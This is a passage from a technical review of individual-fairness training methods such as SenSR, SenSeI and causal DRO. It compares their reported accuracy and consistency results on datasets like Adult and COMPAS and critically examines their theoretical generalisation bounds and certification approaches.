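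None of the methods noticeably reduced accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can stop a classifier from relying on misleading links between gender and occupation. But a gender gap of almost 9 points remained. Men's and women's biographies probably differ in ways that swapping names and pronouns doesn't capture, such as which jobs and achievements they mention.

### Income

Yurochkin and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on ten random splits of 45,222 people from the Adult income data set. They measured consistency in two ways. Spouse consistency is how often a person gets the same prediction whether recorded as a husband or a wife. Gender-and-race consistency is how often a person gets the same prediction under all four combinations of two genders and two racial categories. They also measured the gaps between groups in the shares of high and low earners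 whom the model identified correctly.

Yurochkin and Sun copied the first four rows of the table from their 2019 paper, without running those methods again, and added the last row.

| Method (2019 and 2021 results) | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
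| Sensitive directions projected out | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 40 | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

SenSeI had a smaller gender gap than SenSR, but its balanced accuracy was 2.1 points lower and it was less consistent when gender and race changed. Its spouse consistency was only 0.011 higher, less than SenSR's standard error of 0.012, and the race gaps were almost identical. The smaller gender gap doesn't show that SenSeI offers a better trade-off, because a stricter SenSR model might have matched both its gap and its accuracy.

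The settings also differed. SenSeI used a radius of 0.01 and trained for 200,000 steps, while SenSR used a radius of 0.001 and trained for 12,000. Yurochkin and Sun chose SenSeI's settings with a grid search, which tries many combinations, whereas the 2019 paper says that SenSR needed no such tuning. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two objectives.

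Projection lost the least balanced accuracy of the fair methods, at 0.2 points. Changing gender and race never altered its predictions because it had removed both features, but changing a husband to a wife still altered 13.2% of them, compared with 6.6% for SenSR. An employer would have little reason to choose SenSR over projection unless they were worried about proxies for gender or race as well as direct use of them.

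An ideal SenSR model would also have a gender-and-race consistency of 1, so the measured 0.984 indicates that training did not reach this ideal. SenSeI's lower consistency is less surprising, because a finite ρ can leave some dependence on a sensitive feature.

Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gender gap while lowering balanced accuracy by 1.4 points. It reduced the gap more per point of accuracy lost than SenSR did. However, its consistency was low, which a developer who measured only group gaps would have missed.

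### The claim that penalties perform better

Yurochkin and Sun say the penalty approach has "superior empirical performance". A fair test of this claim would vary each method's settings and compare results at equal accuracy. They did this for SenSeI and CLP on the two text tasks by training with several values of ρ. On toxic comments, a higher ρ made both methods more consistent but less accurate. On biographies, a higher ρ improved consistency without reducing accuracy, so a developer would have no reason to use a low ρ for that task.

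At every value of ρ, SenSeI had a lower counterfactual token score than CLP on both tasks. Comparing the methods at equal ρ overstates SenSeI's advantage, because ρ has a stronger effect when it multiplies a worst-case gap. For example, if a comment's worst counterpart had a squared logit gap of 3 and a random swap had an average squared gap of 1, CLP would need ρ = 15 to apply as large a penalty as SenSeI does at ρ = 5. On toxic comments, SenSeI was more consistent but less accurate than CLP, so the two methods may have been at different points on a similar trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

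On the real data, SenSR's results show only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness for each task. Varying its radius, or mixing its robust loss with the ordinary loss, might give a better one.

The same two researchers helped develop both methods. They are therefore unlikely to have misunderstood SenSR, but they had more reason to tune the newer method carefully, and they tuned it more on Adult.

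Yurochkin and Sun cite a 2019 study by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, which compared several ways of making image classifiers robust to spatial changes such as rotation. They say its results agree with their own finding that a penalty works better than adversarial training. One of the penalties in that study is the mean squared difference between logits, which Yurochkin and Sun also use. This agreement and the success of TRADES against small pixel changes make it more plausible that penalties have a real advantage. But the ranking may not carry over to individual fairness, because researchers know exactly which rotations an image classifier should ignore, whereas SenSR and SenSeI depend on directions estimated from examples.

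### Later tests on tables of data

Zhao and Ng provide a rare comparison of SenSR and SenSeI by researchers who developed neither. In 2026, they trained both on the Adult dataset with the same network design and data preparation. They then counted the people whose predicted probability differed from a weighted average of their neighbours' by more than half a percentage point.

| Method (2026 results) | Balanced accuracy | People above the limit |
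|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on pairs of neighbours | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Zhao and Ng's penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |

SenSR was again more accurate than SenSeI, this time by 5.7 points, while SenSeI gave more uniform predictions. The two simpler penalties did better than SenSeI on both measures. However, Zhao and Ng chose the weights of those penalties to match SenSeI's result on one of these measures, and they report only one setting each for SenSR and SenSeI.

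A model also scores better on their measure if it moves everyone's predictions closer together. The measure doesn't cover what happens when someone's gender or race changes, which is what SenSR and SenSeI train for. SenSR's accuracy was 76.7%, close to the 76.5% that Maity and colleagues measured in 2021 but below the original 78.9%. SenSeI's was 71.0%, well below the original 76.8%. The accuracy of either method is likely to depend heavily on the settings.

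Ehyaei and colleagues compared DRO, using their causal metric, with ordinary and adversarial training, but not with SenSR, SenSeI or any other fairness penalty. They trained logistic regressions on six features from Adult and four from COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the *unfair area*, which is the share of people for whom someone within a causal distance of 0.05 would get a different decision. It also gives the share whose counterfactual twin would get a different decision.

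| Data and training | Accuracy | Unfair area | Different decision for twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 79% | 5% | 2% |
| Adult, adversarial | 79% | 6% | 4% |
| Adult, causal DRO | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 68% | 26% | 22% |
| COMPAS, adversarial | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| COMPAS, causal DRO | 66% | 5% | 1% |

On COMPAS, causal DRO removed most of the unfair area and lowered accuracy by 2 points. On synthetic data, it reduced the unfair area from 40% to 4% and accuracy from 69% to 66%. Adversarial training reduced the unfair area much less on both datasets, because its adversary was not designed to treat twins as identical.

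On Adult, causal DRO lost 6 points of accuracy to reduce an unfair area that was already small. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would beat it on both measures on the standard version of Adult, with about 75% accuracy and an unfair area of zero. Ehyaei and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy, but balanced accuracy would have shown whether the DRO model had learned more than to predict a low income for everyone.

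Ehyaei and colleagues also measured robustness, the share of people whose decision could change after a small shift in their non-sensitive features alone. On COMPAS this was 4% for every method. On Adult it was 4% for causal DRO and 3% for ordinary training, a difference they attribute to the linear causal equations fitting Adult poorly. Almost all of DRO's benefit on the real data therefore came from treating twins alike. Counterfactual training, which needs no transport ball, might have done as well on these data sets, but they did not test it.

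Other recent comparisons also leave out both methods. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) used six data sets to compare only training methods that come with a formal guarantee of individual fairness. These included the penalty of Wicker and colleagues, which uses an upper bound on the output gap. On COMPAS, that penalty made every test prediction independent of recorded race, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 55.4%. Zhang and Sun's own method started from an untrained network that was 55.6% accurate, so the penalty probably made the model give nearly everyone the same prediction.

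Zhang and Sun's own method also reached 100% consistency, with 67.8% accuracy. But their test changes only the protected attribute, so any model that doesn't take that attribute as an input passes automatically, even if it relies on proxies. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) reports higher consistency for its method than for other group-fairness methods, but it uses the same kind of test, with the same limitation. Olson and colleagues use SenSeI only to check whether a learned metric can replace the true one, and they don't compare SenSeI with any other training method.

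### Language models

No published benchmark appears to apply SenSR or SenSeI to a modern language model that writes free text. The measures in the 2021 experiments would not transfer easily to such a model, because prediction consistency requires a clear decision, such as toxic or not toxic, whereas two answers to a request for advice can differ in every sentence and still be equally good. As with BERT, the adversary could also reach points that correspond to no real text.

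The nearest recent evidence comes from Demir and colleagues' work on paired-prompt training. They found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, improved answers overall but widened the differences in their quality between demographic groups. This was partly because the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person, so training could teach the language model to answer different people differently.

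Their methods reduced the differences in quality while preserving overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant. This shows that fairness training can work on language models without an adversary. No one has tested whether a worst-case search would protect people whose race or gender the prompt reveals only indirectly, for example through a dialect or a neighbourhood.

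## What the theory guarantees

A trained model makes decisions about people who were not in its training data, so its worst-case loss has to be low on the whole population as well as on the sample. For a model fixed in advance, ordinary statistics is enough, because averages over random samples approach the population average as the sample grows. But training selects a model from many candidates for its low loss on the sample, and some candidates have a low loss there by chance. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate at once.

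### SenSR's bound

Yurochkin and colleagues write δₙ for the largest difference, over all candidate models, between the worst-case loss on the population and the worst-case loss on n training records. The population loss uses the true fair metric and the sample loss uses the learned one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − t,

δₙ ≤ 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + LeD²/√ε + M√(ln(2/t)/(2n)).

In the first term, C measures how varied the candidate models are. A more varied set is more likely to contain a model that fits the sample by chance.

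The second term comes from the dual variable λ. The robust loss involves a minimum over λ, so the proof has to cover every possible λ as well as every model. D is the largest fair distance between two people, and L bounds how much the loss can change per unit of fair distance. With these limits, the best λ is at most L/√ε.

The third term accounts for error in the learned metric, which makes the transport cost of any move wrong by at most eD². This term doesn't contain n, so more training records reduce it only if they also improve the metric. The last term allows for an unlucky sample, and M is the largest possible loss.

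A model's gap is the difference between its robust loss and its ordinary loss. If some candidate model has a robust loss of at most δ* on the population, the candidate with the lowest robust loss on the sample has a population gap of at most δ* + 2δₙ. For every candidate, the sample gap is within 2δₙ of the population gap, so a developer can use the gap measured on the training records as a certificate of fairness.

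The result about training requires a candidate model that is both fair and accurate, and Yurochkin and colleagues say that any proof would need a condition like this. If the best fair model does no better than a coin toss, its logarithmic loss is 0.69, and the theorem limits the trained model's gap only to 0.69 plus 2δₙ. The result also applies to the exact minimiser of the robust loss, which training a neural network may not find.

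### The size of the bound on real data

The Adult experiment used 36,178 training records and ε = 0.001. In the table, C, L, D and M are 1, t is 0.05 and the metric error e is 0.01.

| Term | Source of error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 48C/√n | Choice among many models | 0.25 |
| 48LD²/√(nε) | Choice of λ | 8.0 |
| LeD²/√ε | Inaccurate metric | 0.32 |
| M√(ln(2/t)/(2n)) | Unlucky sample | 0.007 |

A bound of more than 8 gives no information about a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about 230 million records. Setting L and D to 1 is also generous, because the features are measured in standard deviations and some people may be 10 or more apart. If D is 10 and the loss can differ by 1 between the two most distant people, L is at least 0.1 and the second term is at least 80.

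SenSR may still work on new people, since bounds that cover every candidate model are often very pessimistic. The results on held-out records are better evidence of how it performs, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

The second and third terms also grow without limit as the radius ε approaches zero, the value used in the toxic-comment experiment. The second term grows only because of how the proof works. At radius zero, the robust loss is the average of each person's highest loss along the free directions. This is an ordinary average with no λ to choose, so standard theory can bound its error without dividing by ε.

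The growth of the third term reflects a real problem, since a tiny error in the metric made the earlier audit fail at radius zero. At ε = 0.01, giving the sensitive feature a weight of 0.001 instead of zero lowers the worst-case loss only from 1.2 to about 1.155. The proof bounds this change by λ times the largest error in transport cost, which here is 12.9 × 0.004 = 0.052. The bound is close to the actual change of 0.045, so the third term is more informative than the second.

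### An assumption that excludes unfair models

A more basic problem than the proof's large constants is its assumption that, for every candidate model and every pair of people with the same label, the losses differ by at most L · d(x, x′). Two people at distance zero must therefore have equal losses. In the worked audit, moving the sensitive feature from 1 to −1 raises the loss by 2 over a distance of zero, which violates the bound for every finite L. When the metric assigns zero distance to movement in some directions, the theorem covers only models whose loss is already constant along those directions. It therefore excludes models with the unfairness that SenSR is meant to remove.

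Yurochkin and colleagues comment that L may be large, so most models that meet the assumption are not individually fair in a meaningful sense. This is true if the metric gives sensitive directions a small positive weight, but their experiments use projection metrics, which give those directions zero weight. A small weight also weakens the bound. With a weight of 0.001, the sensitive feature's full range spans a distance of only 0.063. If moving across that range changes the loss by 1, L must be at least 16, and the second term in the table rises from 8 to about 126.

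The assumption also makes the certificate redundant in the Adult example. If the average squared distance moved is at most ε, the average distance is at most √ε, so the gap can't exceed L√ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.032 for every candidate model, trained or not. The certificate's margin of error is above 16, so it can't improve on this bound.

The theorem can be repaired, because the proof uses this assumption only to limit λ. This can be done by replacing each person's loss with their highest loss along the free directions, and assuming that this new loss changes gradually with fair distance. In the worked audit, the new loss is 1 − 2x₂, so L = 2 works even though the model is unfair. The limit on λ at ε = 0.01 is 20, compared with a true value of 10. The repaired theorem covers unfair models, but its second term is just as large.

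### SenSeI's bound

Yurochkin and Sun avoid the assumption by using the range of the model's outputs. Let R(h) be the penalty on the population and R̂(h) the penalty on the sample. With probability at least 1 − t, every candidate model satisfies

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ 48(J + DₓDᵧ/ε)/√n + Dᵧ√(ln(2/t)/(2n)).

J measures the variety of the models' output gaps, Dₓ is the largest fair distance between two people, and Dᵧ is the largest possible difference between two outputs.

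The optimal λ is bounded because the adversary can always leave a person where they are, which produces no output gap and no transport cost. Each person's term in the dual formula is therefore at least zero, so R(h) is at least λε at the optimal λ. Since R(h) can't exceed Dᵧ, this λ is at most Dᵧ/ε. This argument doesn't prevent the model from using a name or any other direction with zero transport cost.

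Dividing by ε instead of √ε does not by itself make SenSeI's bound looser, because its ε limits the average distance, while SenSR's limits the average squared distance. SenSR's radius of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of about 0.032. At that distance, with Dₓ and Dᵧ equal to 1, SenSeI's term is also about 8.

The SenSeI experiments squared the distance, so dividing by ε has its full effect. If both ranges are again 1, the term is about 25 for Adult at ε = 0.01. It is 0.9 for the 280,000 training biographies at ε = 0.1, before adding the term for the variety of models.

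Yurochkin and Sun also prove that the model with the lowest training objective comes close to the lowest possible L(h) + ρR(h) on the population. A two-class model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a penalty of zero and a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so its objective is 0.69. The trained model's objective can be no higher than this, apart from sampling error, so its penalty is at most 0.69/ρ plus that error. The value of 0.69/ρ falls from 0.14 at ρ = 5 to 0.017 at ρ = 40. SenSR's theorem has no setting like ρ, and comparing its trained model with the same constant model shows only that the gap is at most 0.69 plus sampling error.

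Like SenSR's result about training, this one requires the exact minimiser. A separate theorem shows that SenSeI's training steps approach a point where small changes to the model no longer improve the objective, but that point may not be the minimum. The theorem also assumes a smooth objective, whereas the text experiments used ReLU networks, which aren't smooth. The certificate doesn't depend on how the model was trained, because the bound on |R̂(h) − R(h)| holds for every candidate model.

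### Learning the causal model from the same data

Ehyaei and colleagues consider a developer who has to estimate the causal equations, and hence the metric, from data. Their theorem compares the trained model's robust loss on the population with the lowest robust loss that any candidate could achieve. If ε limits the average of dᵖ, the difference is at most

(1/√n) · [c₀ + c₁ε^(−(p−1)/p) + c₂ε^(−(p−1)/p) · n^(1/2−η) + c₃√(ln(2/t))],

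with probability at least 1 − 2t. The constants c₀, c₁ and c₃ correspond to SenSR's terms for the variety of models, the choice of λ and an unlucky sample. The constant c₂ accounts for the estimated metric, whose error they assume shrinks in proportion to n^(−η).

The effect of a small radius depends on p. For p = 2, the second term contains 1/√ε, as SenSR's does. For p = 1, the power of ε is zero, so the radius disappears from the bound. With Adult's number of records and L = D = 1, the second term is then about 0.5 at every radius. This is half the range of a loss bounded by 1, but much better than SenSR's bound at ε = 0.001.

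If η is 1/2, the metric error shrinks as fast as the other errors, but if η is 1/4, halving the metric error takes 16 times as many records. If a hidden factor affects both education and income, the estimated equations may stay wrong however many records the developer collects, and the theorem no longer applies.

Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the loss changes gradually, but under causal shifts in a person's features. The printed condition leaves out the size of the shift. Elsewhere in their framework, these shifts affect only the non-sensitive background terms, such as a talent for study. If the same is true here, the loss may still jump when gender changes, so the assumption doesn't exclude unfair models.

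### A cheaper check on held-out records

A developer who wants to certify one finished model can avoid most of these terms. By weak duality, for any fixed λ, the worst-case loss on the population is at most λε plus the population average of each person's highest penalised loss. If the developer fixes both the model and λ before looking at m held-out records, the probability that the average on those records understates the population average by more than M√(ln(1/t)/(2m)) is at most t.

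Each split of Adult leaves 9,044 records for testing. With M = 1 and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 0.013. The calculation needs no limit on L or D and works at any radius.

The guarantee requires the true maximum for each person, or a proven upper bound on it. A gradient search can't ensure either, however many held-out records the developer uses. The training-set certificates of SenSR and SenSeI have the same weakness.

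### Certificates for every input

All the guarantees so far limit averages, so they can't rule out severe unfairness to a few people. Verification programs try to prove that a network treats every possible person fairly. One such program, Fairify, divides the possible inputs into regions and searches each region for a person who would get a different decision if a protected trait changed.

Proving that a trained network is individually fair is hard. Zhang and Sun report that Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers from the research literature, could not decide on the other 6 and proved none fair. For one income classifier with about 85% accuracy, it spent 178 minutes on 21 of 16,000 regions. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey of exact methods, Vidal and Ferry (2026) note that leading solvers for one common class of combinatorial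 optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but they still regard scale as an important challenge.

Certified training produces a model whose individual fairness is easier to prove. The method in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), known as LCIFR, first trains an encoder that maps similar people to nearby points. It then trains a classifier to give the same decision throughout a small region around each point. Each certificate is local, covering one person and those similar to them, and the method may fail to certify some people.

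Wicker and colleagues instead certify an average. They use an upper bound on output gaps, so an incomplete search can't make the model look fairer than it is. They argue that an average guarantee covers the people a model is likely to be used on and constrains the model less severely than a guarantee for every possible input.

Zhang and Sun start from a network that is already fair and try to keep it fair during training. The starting weights are close to zero, so the protected trait doesn't affect any decision. The verifier Fairify can prove this, and the proof took 38 minutes on the Adult dataset. During training, they randomly change the recorded trait for some people. A trait with k possible values keeps its true value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1), and they choose γ so that, on average, the updates don't make the network depend on the trait.

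Zhang and Sun present the result as a guarantee for every input, but their main theorem shows only that an updated network is *expected* to remain fair. Consider a single weight on a trait coded as −1 or 1. For the average update to be zero, γ must be zero, which replaces the trait with a coin toss. In a batch of 64 people, the tosses split evenly only about 10% of the time, so most batches can push the weight slightly away from zero. They show that large deviations are unlikely with enough samples, but a small weight can still change the decision for someone close to the cut-off. They report verification only for the starting networks.

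The first figure in each table cell is the share of people in the test set whose prediction stayed the same when the trait changed, and the second is accuracy. As in the COMPAS test, a model that never receives the trait would score 100% on the first measure. The Health dataset contains medical claims, and the Law dataset records whether law students passed the bar exam.

| Data and trait (2025 results) | Ordinary training | LCIFR | Wicker and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
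|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.4% / 83.3% | 100% / 83.1% | 99.7% / 83.2% | 100% / 83.2% |
| German credit, age | 88.5% / 75.5% | 100% / 74.5% | 100% / 70.5% | 100% / 75.5% |
| Health, gender | 64.1% / 80.7% | 99.1% / 80.9% | 100% / 68.9% | 100% / 80.7% |
| Law, gender | 25.6% / 84.4% | 51.1% / 84.4% | 90.4% / 84.0% | 100% / 84.4% |

With LCIFR, predictions for 2,191 people in the Law data still depended on gender, which shows that a local guarantee can leave many people uncovered. Wicker and colleagues' method made every prediction on the Health data independent of gender, but its accuracy was barely above the 68.0% of Zhang and Sun's starting network.

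Zhang and Sun's training took 122 seconds on the Adult dataset, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. Their main networks had five small hidden layers. They also trained a network with about 8.4 million weights, which is large for a table of personal data but far smaller than a modern language model.

### Fairness as stability

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) describe both individual and group fairness as stability when a population changes. For individual fairness, they consider populations of one person and prove that a model satisfies Dwork and colleagues' rule exactly when, for every distance r, moving any person by at most r changes the model's output for that person by at most L · r.

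The restriction to one person matters because changes can cancel out in a larger population. Suppose two applicants differ only in their names, and the model gives one a 70% chance of a callback and the other 30%. If they exchange names, one still has a 70% chance and the other 30%, so the population's distribution of outputs doesn't change. Changing only one applicant's name reveals the difference of 40 percentage points. SenSeI's penalty also detects it, because it compares each person's output with that of their own counterpart.

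This result restates individual fairness but doesn't provide a new way to train for it. Taturyan and colleagues leave such methods to future work and develop the idea for groups. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population rises from zero to 100%. The rate is stable only if the groups have equal approval rates. Their method combines models trained on different group shares to keep the overall rate near a chosen target. When trained on Californians and tested on predicting income in 11 other states, their method stayed closer to the target than the methods they compared it with.

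They also argue that DRO can give vacuous guarantees against changes in group proportions. Suppose the training data contain two equal groups, and either group may make up 10–90% of the future population. A ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence needs a radius of at least 0.37 to cover this range. But that ball also contains populations in which the makeup of each group has changed, and the worst case may be one of these.

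For example, suppose a model is wrong about 5% of one group and 15% of the other. Changing the groups' shares within the permitted range can raise the overall error rate from 10% to at most 14%. An adversary that can choose any distribution in the ball can raise it to about 43% by giving extra weight to the people the model gets wrong. More data would not lower that figure, because the ball has to stay large enough to cover the change in shares.

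The argument doesn't apply directly to SenSR, whose ball uses transport distance, but a similar problem arises if a developer uses a transport ball to prepare for changes in group shares. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, the transport distance between the minority and everyone else was 0.8, so raising the minority's share from 10% to 20% requires a radius of 0.08. A ball of that size also lets the adversary move 8% of borrowers from the high-credit cluster to the low one while keeping their original labels. This objection is much weaker at the small radii used for individual fairness, where the adversary mostly changes sensitive features.
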